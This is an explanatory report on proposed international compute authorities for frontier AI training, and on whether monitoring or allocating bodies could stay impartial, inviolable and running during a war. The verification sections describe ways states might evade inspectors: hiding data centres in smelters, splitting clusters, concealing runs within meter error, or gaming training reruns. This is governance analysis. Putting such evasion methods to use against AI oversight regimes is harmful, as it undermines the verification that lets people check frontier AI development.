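# International bodies for frontier AI training compute, and whether they could stay neutral in war

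## What a compute authority would be, and three meanings of neutrality

A compute authority would be an international body that monitors the computing power used to train the most capable AI systems, or shares it out among states. None exists yet. Proposals for one are usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, or on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and use together.

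It is less clear what would happen to such a body if two of its members went to war. Armies already use AI. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council in November 2026 that current wars have become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A belligerent (a state that is party to an armed conflict) would want to hide its own computing power, see its enemy's, and take as much as it can of any shared stock. If the authority gave one side what it wanted, the other would soon leave.

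### Training compute

To train a model, a developer runs it on huge amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, other things being equal, so lawmakers have used it as a first sign of which models deserve attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

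The sum itself is simple:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

The third factor is there because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Take 100,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second (roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip), working at 40% of capacity for 90 days. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so:

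$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^6 \approx 3 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is about thirty times the European threshold. The factors trade off against each other, so a quarter of the chips running for four times as long gives the same total. An inspector who knows only how many chips a country has can therefore work out how much training it could do in a year, but not how much it did.

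Compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of a frontier model, which are algorithms, data and skilled people. Algorithms can be copied easily, most of the data is already public, and people can move. Chips are physical objects that have to be manufactured, shipped, and installed by the tens of thousands in buildings with a very large power supply, and an outsider can count them at every step. Few firms are involved, too. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make chips at the leading edge.

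Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. As algorithms improve, they get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed FLOP threshold misses more of the capable models. The fixed address and conspicuous power supply that make a large stock of chips easy to count also make it easy to find and hit in a war.

### Who holds the world's AI compute

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. For October 2025 it gives 1,079,000 H100 equivalents (chips of all kinds, converted into the number of H100s with the same computing power) for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 together. The figures rest on data about AI supercomputers from Epoch AI, a research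 group, which covers large machines and doesn't count every chip. They are also more than a year old, and companies have kept building quickly, so the totals are surely too low by now and the ranking is more reliable than the numbers.

The training run in the example above would need more chips than those six G7 countries combined had in that count. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 chips, would need about 375 days to do what 100,000 chips do in 90, if its chips ran at the speed assumed in the example. Cost is also an obstacle. Abecassis and colleagues reproduce projections in which the cost of the leading training run rises from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster of chips from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

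A compute authority without the United States and China would monitor only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, however many members it had. If two middling members went to war, nearly all the compute would belong to countries outside the war, and the dispute would be over access to it. A war between the United States and China would make belligerents of the countries that own about nine tenths of the compute the authority was meant to monitor.

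### Monitoring and allocating

A monitoring body counts chips and checks training runs. It has information, and its leverage over members is its right to inspect them, but it owns no computing power for them to use. An allocating body decides who may use a shared stock of chips or computing time, called the compute pool. The IAEA comparison fits the monitoring body, and CERN is closer to the allocating body.

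The case for pooling compute is that training a model is a single large expense, which stays the same however many people use the result. A group of states can therefore split a bill that none of them could pay alone. The cost of using a model, by contrast, grows with the number of users, and each country bears the cost of its own use. Abecassis and colleagues argue on this basis that mid-sized powers should train frontier models jointly.

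War creates different problems for the two kinds of body. The monitoring body knows where a belligerent's chips are and roughly what they are doing, which the enemy's intelligence service and targeting staff would like to learn. A government at war therefore has an obvious reason to shut the inspectors out. For an allocating body, the worry is less about secrets than about favoring one side. Computing time granted to a belligerent for weather forecasting frees its own chips for other uses, while refusing both sides hurts the one with fewer chips at home. Even keeping last year's timetable is a choice that one of the two governments will resent.

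One organisation could both carry out inspections and run the shared pool of computing time. Some would see an advantage in this, since a member that turned inspectors away could lose its share of the pool. In wartime, however, a dispute over inspections could also become a dispute over computing time.

### What "neutral" can mean

In the law of war, a neutral is a state that stays out of the fighting. That definition doesn't fit a compute authority, which is not a state and may have members that are fighting. Neutrality can mean three other things for such a body.

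*Impartiality*: the body applies the same rules to both sides.

*Inviolability*: the warring states do not attack, seize or obstruct its staff, sites and data.

*Continuity*: it goes on doing its work during the war.

A body can keep one kind of neutrality and lose another without anybody acting in bad faith. Suppose a monitoring body has its seat in a country at peace, and two of its members, Arden and Brava, go to war. The body has a sensible rule that no inspector travels without a safe route. Arden's air force has closed Brava's airports, while Arden's own are open, so inspections continue in Arden and stop in Brava. The body is still inviolable, because nobody has interfered with its inspectors or files, and still impartial, because the same rule applies to both countries. But half of the work that matters has stopped, and Arden can now say that nobody knows what Brava is training, even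 though Arden's own bombers caused the gap.

The director might accept written declarations from Brava in place of visits. This would let some work continue but hold Arden to a stricter standard than its enemy. Or she might withdraw the inspectors from Arden as well, which would treat the two countries alike but stop the authority's work in both. Whether the authority stayed neutral depends on which of the three meanings is used, and a treaty that promises neutrality without specifying a meaning leaves that choice to her.

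### The diplomatic position in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, governments were pursuing four efforts relevant to an international body for AI. On the terms reported so far, none of them would count AI chips or ration frontier training compute.

The proposal that sounds most like a monitoring body came from Norway and Finland in September. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and President Alexander Stubb proposed that UN members work towards an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the IAEA, Anews reported. The appeal also asks for mandatory tests before a company deploys a model, independent audits, and joint reporting of serious incidents. As reported, it sets its thresholds by what a system can do and doesn't mention FLOP or chips. Compute might be added to the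 plan later for verification, because the size of a training run is one of the few things about a model that an outsider could hope to measure.

Guterres made his own call on 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Reports differ on how much he asked for. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) says he urged states to develop a framework within a year, with independent oversight. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes a much weaker request, that they "begin discussions" on one. It also notes that he leaves office at the end of December, so any deadline would fall to his successor. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements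 for oversight. States could do all of that without counting chips. Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* explained the week before that the organisers did not intend the summit to negotiate rules or set up a new regime.

Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the type of chip that includes the H100, to give countries access to a basic level of computing power, Xinhua reported. These pools would be small allocating bodies for countries with almost no AI compute, and would provide far less than a frontier training run needs. The proposal has no treaty or budget so far.

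The United States and China, which hold nine tenths of the compute, are talking about AI, but not about a compute authority. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's announcement in September that the dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue included an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, and a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points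 out that no written statement from the talks includes this.

The United States controls China's access to compute unilaterally. On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier model. An authority that included both countries would have to replace these controls or operate alongside them. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

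China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has gone furthest of the four and is no longer a proposal. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) records that 29 states, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. The number of signatories has since risen to 38. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 country or EU member signed. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a Russian notice on the agreement, gives 26 November 2026 as the date of entry into force, though that may be only the date Russia's own acceptance took effect.

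The fullest account of WAICO's terms is *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a comment piece by the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik (Сытник) in the newspaper *Kommersant*. Each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The organisation may deal only with civilian uses of AI. It will coordinate standards, train specialists, run joint projects and help match supply with demand. The last two tasks could involve computing power, but Sytnik describes no authority to inspect data centres or ration chips. If WAICO ever shared out computing time, someone would have to decide whether a belligerent's request was civilian. It has no standing panel of independent experts, so the decision would fall to the secretariat or to a council in which the belligerent votes.

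WAICO would also be seen as belonging to one side before any war between the large powers began. Kazakhstan belongs both to WAICO and to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI and chip supply. Washington has drafted but not yet issued a warning that states joining the rival Chinese system could lose their place in the American one.

At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, a foreign ministry official from Iran, a founding member, asked for fair and affordable access to computing power for all countries. He also accused the United States and Israel of using AI in their war against Iran, in a strike that he said killed 168 pupils at a school in Minab. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports both remarks.

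## How a monitoring body would count chips and check training runs

A monitoring body would start with what its members declared about their chips and data centres. Inspectors would check the count, look at what the chips were doing, follow up anything odd, and report any breaches. The details so far come from proposals.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, published the most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will to adopt the articles. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a milder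 International AI Agency, which would promote frontier AI, as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy, and check that developers met agreed safety standards.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspectors' job into four questions. Did the developer do the training it declared? Did that training follow the rules? Is a declared data centre also doing undeclared work? Does the state have undeclared data centres? A cheat has to deceive the inspectors on only one of these, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

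### The limits in the MIRI draft

Under the draft, no member may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or let anyone on its territory do so. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, but smaller ones don't. Models that exist when the agreement takes effect may be trained further with up to 10^23 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly three times the limit for new models, and the 90-day run calculated in the previous section would use three hundred times that limit.

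Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose compute thresholds instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses compute thresholds as a stand-in, because the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough to use anything better. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. They therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods, though such research is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

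Monitoring starts above 16 H100 equivalents. Any larger cluster has to be in a facility that the state has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely cross the line by accident. At low numerical precision an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. If sixteen of them work at half capacity, the total is:

$$16 \times 2 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5 = 1.6 \times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP per second}$$

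At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is too slow to be much use for a banned run. A cluster of 100,000 chips reaches 10^24 in under three hours, so if inspectors lose sight of a large site for one afternoon, they can no longer confirm that it wasn't used for a banned run.

### Declaring and finding the chips

Within 120 days, each state would give the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's inspectorate, a register of its clusters. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. States would update it at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, they would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction.

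Scher and colleagues would let large data centres stay where they are under private ownership, but they want clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips moved into a manageable number of shared facilities. They suggest that inspectors should be able to reach each site within 12 hours of leaving an airport with scheduled international flights.

A government could leave a site off the register, or split a large cluster into groups of sixteen chips. It might also not know about every chip on its territory. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says more generally that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

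Belfield would start by giving each advanced chip a unique ID and having six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) report transfers to a registry. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be held responsible. The count would then depend less on any one government's honesty. It would still miss chips sold before the registry opened and chips that a country outside the scheme makes for itself.

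How easily inspectors could find an undeclared site depends mostly on its size. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellites can pick up the substations, power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Their timetable therefore has inspectors start with sites above 10,000 chips on the first day, reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and take two years over the rest. Inspectors would depend on sales records, interviews with technicians, and police work to find the small sites.

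A determined state could hide a data centre inside an aluminium smelter, where heavy power use looks normal, so inspectors might have to visit smelters too. Even then, no single visit can rule out undeclared sites elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this problem of proving a negative among the main challenges of checking an AI agreement.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

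Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether anyone is training a new model on them or only running a finished one for users, which is called inference. MIRI's draft allows inference with existing models. One crude way to allow inference but prevent large-scale training is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training at that scale needs much faster connections between chips than inference does.

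For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state has to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute before the run starts. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. They also check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list.

It is harder to make sure that the declared run is the only one. Baker and colleagues describe a method in which the developer saves intermediate results from the training, and inspectors repeat selected parts of it on computers they trust to see whether they get the same results. The method also uses power meters and other sensors to separately estimate how much computing the site did, and the declared work should account for all of it. A developer might still cheat by designing code or data to pass the partial rerun, or by hiding a small run within the meters'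 margin of error.

That error could hide a training run. At 40% of capacity, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. If the meters were accurate only to within 5%, the unmeasured 5% would be enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in six days. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for violations that take thousands of chips several months, so the methods suit a high threshold better than MIRI's low one.

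Belfield's proposed agency would do most of its checking remotely, with cryptographic tests that show whether chips are in use without revealing what they compute. Its inspectors would visit only the largest clusters, perhaps opening a few randomly chosen racks to check the monitoring equipment for tampering. He treats even these visits as a distant goal, and points out that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections.

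### What works today and what needs research

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues grouped the possible methods into six layers and judged that any one layer could in principle be enough to answer all four questions.

| Layer | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A signed record of what each chip ran | Some chips have early versions, probably hackable; older chips may need replacing |
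| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Engineers still have to develop the analysis and vet the devices |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns | Whether declared work matches total computing | Can fit existing chips; technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden sites and false declarations | Ready; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Ready; depends on how well people lie |
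| National intelligence | Evidence on any of the four questions | In use; outsiders struggle to check it |

A body that opened next year could send people to inspect buildings, read sales records and talk to engineers. It could not yet rely on remote equipment to detect what a hostile state was training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that would work against a capable state cheating in secret, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress towards them. Scher and colleagues want inspectors permanently on site until such features exist.

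On 24 November 2026, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Judging by the labels alone, an inspector's visit would count as oversight, a rerun of the training as proof, and a tap or meter in the data centre as infrastructure. If that reading is right, war would affect the three approaches differently, because a closed airport would stop an inspector's visit but a tap might keep recording.

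Amodo writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is still building tools and needs companies and governments to say which claims they most want to check. As a developer of these tools, it has an interest in the answer. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends setting up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. That advice has a drawback in wartime, because the parts available early are the ones that depend on people being able to travel and talk freely.

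### Suspicions, breaches and leaving the agreement

Most suspicions would start with ambiguous evidence, such as a power reading that doesn't match the declared work. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps: ask for clarification, investigate, demand closer monitoring, ask for a temporary shutdown, and only then impose partial penalties.

MIRI's draft sets deadlines for handling complaints. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, another member can ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected state then has 24 hours to open the site, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it before then. That should stop anyone from driving away with thousands of chips, but a day is plenty of time to delete files. Each country has to accept at most 20 such inspections a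 year and has a say in who the inspectors are.

An Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, decides whether to inspect. It acts by consensus, so each of them can block an inspection of itself. The council also appoints the head of the inspectorate and sets the budget, and either member can veto the inspectorate's decisions. MIRI's draft cites a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose companion text has a different design. In that text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a council of fifteen states approves challenge inspections by majority, and neither the United States nor China can veto them.

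If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions. These include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A state may also act without waiting for the council if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, although it should treat force as a last resort and publish its reasons. The other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the council reviews it afterwards. Since the council needs consensus, it would struggle to condemn an American or Chinese strike.

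A state can leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, which is the standard wording in arms control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either transfer its monitored clusters and advanced chipmaking machines to places the council approves or permanently disable them. Other states may still take Protective Actions against it after it leaves. A government at war would have an obvious reason to withdraw but little incentive to meet the conditions for leaving.

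### Who gets to see the information

Checking a training run exposes a company's most valuable secrets, and sometimes a government's. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets.

Baker and colleagues propose protecting secrets with a small computing cluster that both sides would inspect and seal. It could take in large amounts of data but release very little, perhaps only whether the model had passed. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a similar data centre that both sides have checked, along with special-purpose monitoring devices installed elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a related technique in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, using chips that process encrypted data without showing it to their owner. Baker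 and colleagues expect current versions of these chips to be vulnerable to hackers.

The MIRI draft relies more on rules. Staff look at data under supervision, the site logs their access, and inspectors can't take storage devices away. But the inspectorate must pass everything it has, unfiltered, to the United States and China, including registers and inspection results. Scher and colleagues think both countries would insist on judging the evidence for themselves. In the *Tentative Draft*, the agency instead keeps declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. If it does, it gives every member enough information to judge the case.

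The difference could be serious in a war between Arden and Brava, the two imaginary countries of the previous section. Under MIRI's rules, a great power allied with Arden would routinely receive Brava's register. The inspectors would have no right to withhold it and could not control where it went next. If the United States and China fought each other, each would already have the other's register.

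### When the inspected country is at war

An enemy could use that register to choose military targets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this risk for declarations of ownership. They respond that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that states could also protect data centres through deterrence and physical shielding. But those two countries exchanged their lists in peacetime, and each could retaliate against an attack with nuclear weapons. Brava may have nothing comparable to deter a strike on a data centre.

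An enemy with good satellites would know about the largest sites anyway. It would learn more from the register about the smaller ones, and about which buildings had the best chips and connections. The register's information would be up to three months old, which is still fairly current for information about buildings.

MIRI's plan increases the danger by concentrating chips, partly so that they are in places that are "easier to surveil and disable". A country under bombardment would want to scatter them. The draft forbids splitting clusters to avoid monitoring, but allows emergency transfers for security reasons if the state reports them as soon as practicable. Brava could therefore move its chips out of danger, but would then have to tell the inspectors where it had put them.

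Inspections would probably stop early in a war, as the IAEA's have in recent wars. The body could still use satellite images, which don't require either side's permission, and Nvidia's sales records, which are kept outside the war zone. From these it could roughly estimate how many chips each side had, but it would learn almost nothing about how they were being used. Each side would also start hiding things from satellites, even if it had promised in peacetime not to.

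Failures of remote monitoring are harder to interpret. If the signal from a power meter stops, headquarters cannot tell whether a bomb cut the line or an official unplugged the meter. A sealed device that stored its own readings would help inspectors reconstruct events after the war. It would not reassure the enemy during the war, and a large site could break MIRI's limit in just those three hours.

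War would also make human sources scarcer and less trustworthy. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a hidden data centre would risk a charge of treason. Intelligence agencies would work harder, but MIRI's inspectorate relies on member states for much of its intelligence, and in wartime the most eager informants about Brava would be in Arden. If the body acted on their tips without checking them, it would be working for one side, but checking them would require the access it had just lost.

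### Can a body that names violators be neutral?

An inspectorate whose findings expose a state to sanctions or air strikes is hard to call neutral. Under MIRI's draft, Arden could attack Brava's data centres and cite the inspectors' data as its credible evidence. Scher and colleagues partly address this by barring states from using Protective Actions as a pretext for wider military aims and requiring the attacker to stop once the danger has passed. But these rules depend on other states being able to tell a protective strike from an ordinary one, and during a war Arden would have both protective and military motives.

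The usual reply is to separate fact-finding from enforcement. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA does this by having its staff verify compliance and referring apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Inspectors who have no say over the punishment can apply the same test to both belligerents without judging which deserves to win. This protects impartiality in the sense used here. It protects inviolability less, because a government that expects a damaging report has a reason to keep inspectors out, whoever acts on the findings.

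Checking and punishing also have to be separate in practice. Belfield gives them to different institutions. His agency would check safety standards, and a separate Secure Chips Agreement would stop members from exporting large numbers of advanced chips to countries that failed. But if the export ban follows automatically, the agency's finding is in effect the penalty. That penalty would at least take effect slowly, since the country would keep the chips it had and fall behind over a few years. Belfield also expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, so careful procedure would do little to make it look neutral in a war between China and one of those allies.

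In wartime, a monitoring body is less likely to find a violation than to report that it could not check. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This is sensible in peacetime, because otherwise a state could hide a violation by refusing inspectors entry. But it would punish Brava, whose airports Arden has bombed, for Arden's actions. A neutral body would need a separate finding, with no penalty, for sites it could not reach through no fault of the state concerned. MIRI's draft instead imposes a severe penalty, requiring a state to switch off a site's chips if the inspectorate can't get sufficient assurance about them. Inspectors or approved equipment must then keep confirming that the chips are off.

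## How an allocating body would share computing time in peace and in war

An allocating body would run its own machines, so it wouldn't need access to a member's data centre to know how the chips were being used. The hard part would be deciding who may use them. The published designs differ on that and on what members would receive. In some, members would get computing time, while in others the body would keep the chips for its own projects and give members finished models, scientific results or a share of the profits.

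### Four designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single, heavily guarded laboratory, the only place in the world where anyone could legally train advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.) Every signatory would ban training runs above a set threshold elsewhere on its territory. The suggested threshold, 10^24 FLOP, is the same as the limit in MIRI's later draft. Any country could join, although Hausenloy and colleagues imagine powerful states such as the United States and China starting the project. Signatories would support the laboratory together and share its benefits "equitably", but the paper gives no formula for contributions, ownership or shares. Outsiders would be guaranteed no benefits, and members would restrict outsiders' access to AI chips.

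In its basic form, MAGIC would not share out computing time. The first benefits would be scientific results, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share with one more member. Hausenloy and colleagues add in a footnote that some versions could include a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that people could use remotely while its operators monitored what users ran. They don't say who could use it or how much time each user would get, both of which a war would put in dispute.

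*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries that commercial developers serve badly. It would resemble Gavi, which pools money to buy vaccines for poor countries. Several of the paper's contributors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, the kind of company such a partnership would buy from.

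Ho and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that a country could get access to the Collaborative's technology in return for stricter regulation at home or limits on military AI. They add that it may be necessary to exclude states likely to use AI "in non-peaceful ways". That condition is harder to apply in wartime. A country defending itself against an invasion is using force, and Ho and colleagues don't say whether it would lose access.

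The most exact figures are in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a work-in-progress note by a research group, whose author expects many of the details to be wrong. It borrows from Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would own the models. Ownership of the project itself would be divided like this:

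| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| For sale to later members and large companies | 23% |

Half of the 10% would be split equally among countries and the other half by population. With 190 countries, each would get about 0.026% from the equal split. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The project would use it to train models, and members would receive profits, influence, and the right to buy advanced chips. They would need the project's approval to train their own models above 10^27 FLOP.

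Forethought's plan treats non-members in good standing better than MAGIC does. They can buy access to some of the project's models and receive part of the profits. A non-member keeps its good standing if it has not trained a model above the limit without permission and has not attacked a member, including by cyberattack. A country that loses its good standing is cut off from all AI-related trade. The founders together hold 67% of the votes, just enough for the two-thirds majority that such a decision needs.

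The rule on aggression protects only members. If Arden, a member, attacked Brava, an outsider, Arden would keep its rights, but Brava could lose access to AI trade altogether for attacking Arden. Forethought includes a promise to outsiders that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty, but no way to enforce it against a member. This arrangement is closer to an alliance than to a body that applies the same rules to both sides.

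Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of middle powers that would leave out the United States and China. Members could contribute money, chips, data or skilled people, and receive licences and access in proportion to their contribution. Some countries could join as founders and others only as research partners. The partnership would have a few main sites and could link data centres in several countries for one large training run. The founders would decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly, so outsiders' access is still undecided. Abecassis and colleagues list stronger military capabilities among the benefits for members and do not present the partnership as neutral.

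The effect of a war on members would depend on whether the body gives them copies of models or computing time. A government that already has a copy of a model can go on using it whatever the body decides, but one that relies on computing time loses it as soon as the body closes its account.

### What exists on a small scale

The nearest thing to an international compute pool is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers and allocates time on them. Its board consists of the European Commission, 35 participating states and three private members, according to its *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025).

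Under the 2021 regulation that governs EuroHPC, the EU pays up to half the cost of a top machine and gets a proportional share of its computing time. The country or countries hosting the machine get the rest. EuroHPC then divides the EU's share among users. Public-sector users pay nothing, and reviewers normally choose between their proposals. Companies pay a market price for time for commercial work, which may take up no more than 20% of the EU's time on any machine.

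The grants are small by frontier standards. IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by the Czech national supercomputing centre, lists awards for industrial AI from 5,000 GPU hours, which take two working days to arrange, to 2,400,000. (A GPU hour is one chip working for one hour.) At the chip speed and 40% use assumed in the earlier examples, the largest award comes to:

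$$2.4 \times 10^6 \times 3600 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is close to what DeepSeek-V3 took, and about a ninetieth of the 90-day run on 100,000 chips.

EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* describes its users as European scientists, companies and public bodies. EuroHPC JU's list of countries whose users may apply to its AI sites also includes non-EU countries such as Britain, Türkiye, Tunisia and Ukraine, but not Russia. EuroHPC therefore accepts applications from one side in a current war and not from the other. This is consistent with its rules, which base eligibility mainly on a country's ties to EU programmes. Its board can admit users from other countries in justified cases, but must consider the EU's interests when it does.

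Under the 2021 regulation, use of the machines "shall focus on civilian applications", which restricts military work but does not ban it. Commercial users face a stricter rule. ENCCS (2021), the Swedish centre that helps companies use EuroHPC's machines, described commercial access as exclusively for civilian applications and closed to countries and people under an EU embargo.

The regulation also has an exception for the EU itself. If the EU asks, EuroHPC's executive director must grant direct access for health and climate emergencies, other crises, or cases that the EU considers "essential for its security and defence". In a neutral compute authority, a clause like this would let one belligerent get computing time ahead of other users. Leaving the clause out would not stop a government from demanding time on machines in its own territory.

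The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) will expand EuroHPC by adding "AI gigafactories", sites meant for training and running very large models. The Council expects each to need at least three to four times as many top processors as the best existing AI sites in the EU. Companies from a non-EU country may get access through an agreement between that country and EuroHPC. The regulation describes the purpose as European competitiveness and sovereignty, so the larger pool would be even harder to present as belonging to all countries.

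Switzerland's International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) is smaller and less tied to a bloc. The Swiss foreign ministry launched it in Davos in January 2024 with the technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. Its other partners include Data Science Africa and LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. ICAIN helps researchers who lack computing power, especially in poorer countries, get time on its partners' machines for projects with a public benefit. It has no large stock of chips and depends on its partners' consent. An army would lose little if ICAIN closed its account, so we can't learn much from ICAIN about how a government would treat a frontier-scale pool.

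Larger schemes could make that access part of a treaty bargain. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) argues that most countries won't accept binding rules on the most dangerous AI unless they get access to the technology in return, and suggests regional compute pools as one way to provide it. He warns that many poorer countries think the similar bargain in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty was never properly kept. If a pool suspended a member at war, that member could make the same complaint and might stop observing the limits it had accepted in exchange for access.

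### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Ho and colleagues mention the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank as one model for their Collaborative. The bank is useful here because its criteria for supply were public years before any fuel arrived. The IAEA owns about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor, and stores it at a metals plant in Oskemen in eastern Kazakhstan. Voluntary donors paid for the uranium, which arrived in 2019. A country can ask for it as a last resort when its normal supply fails.

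The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the conditions in December 2010:

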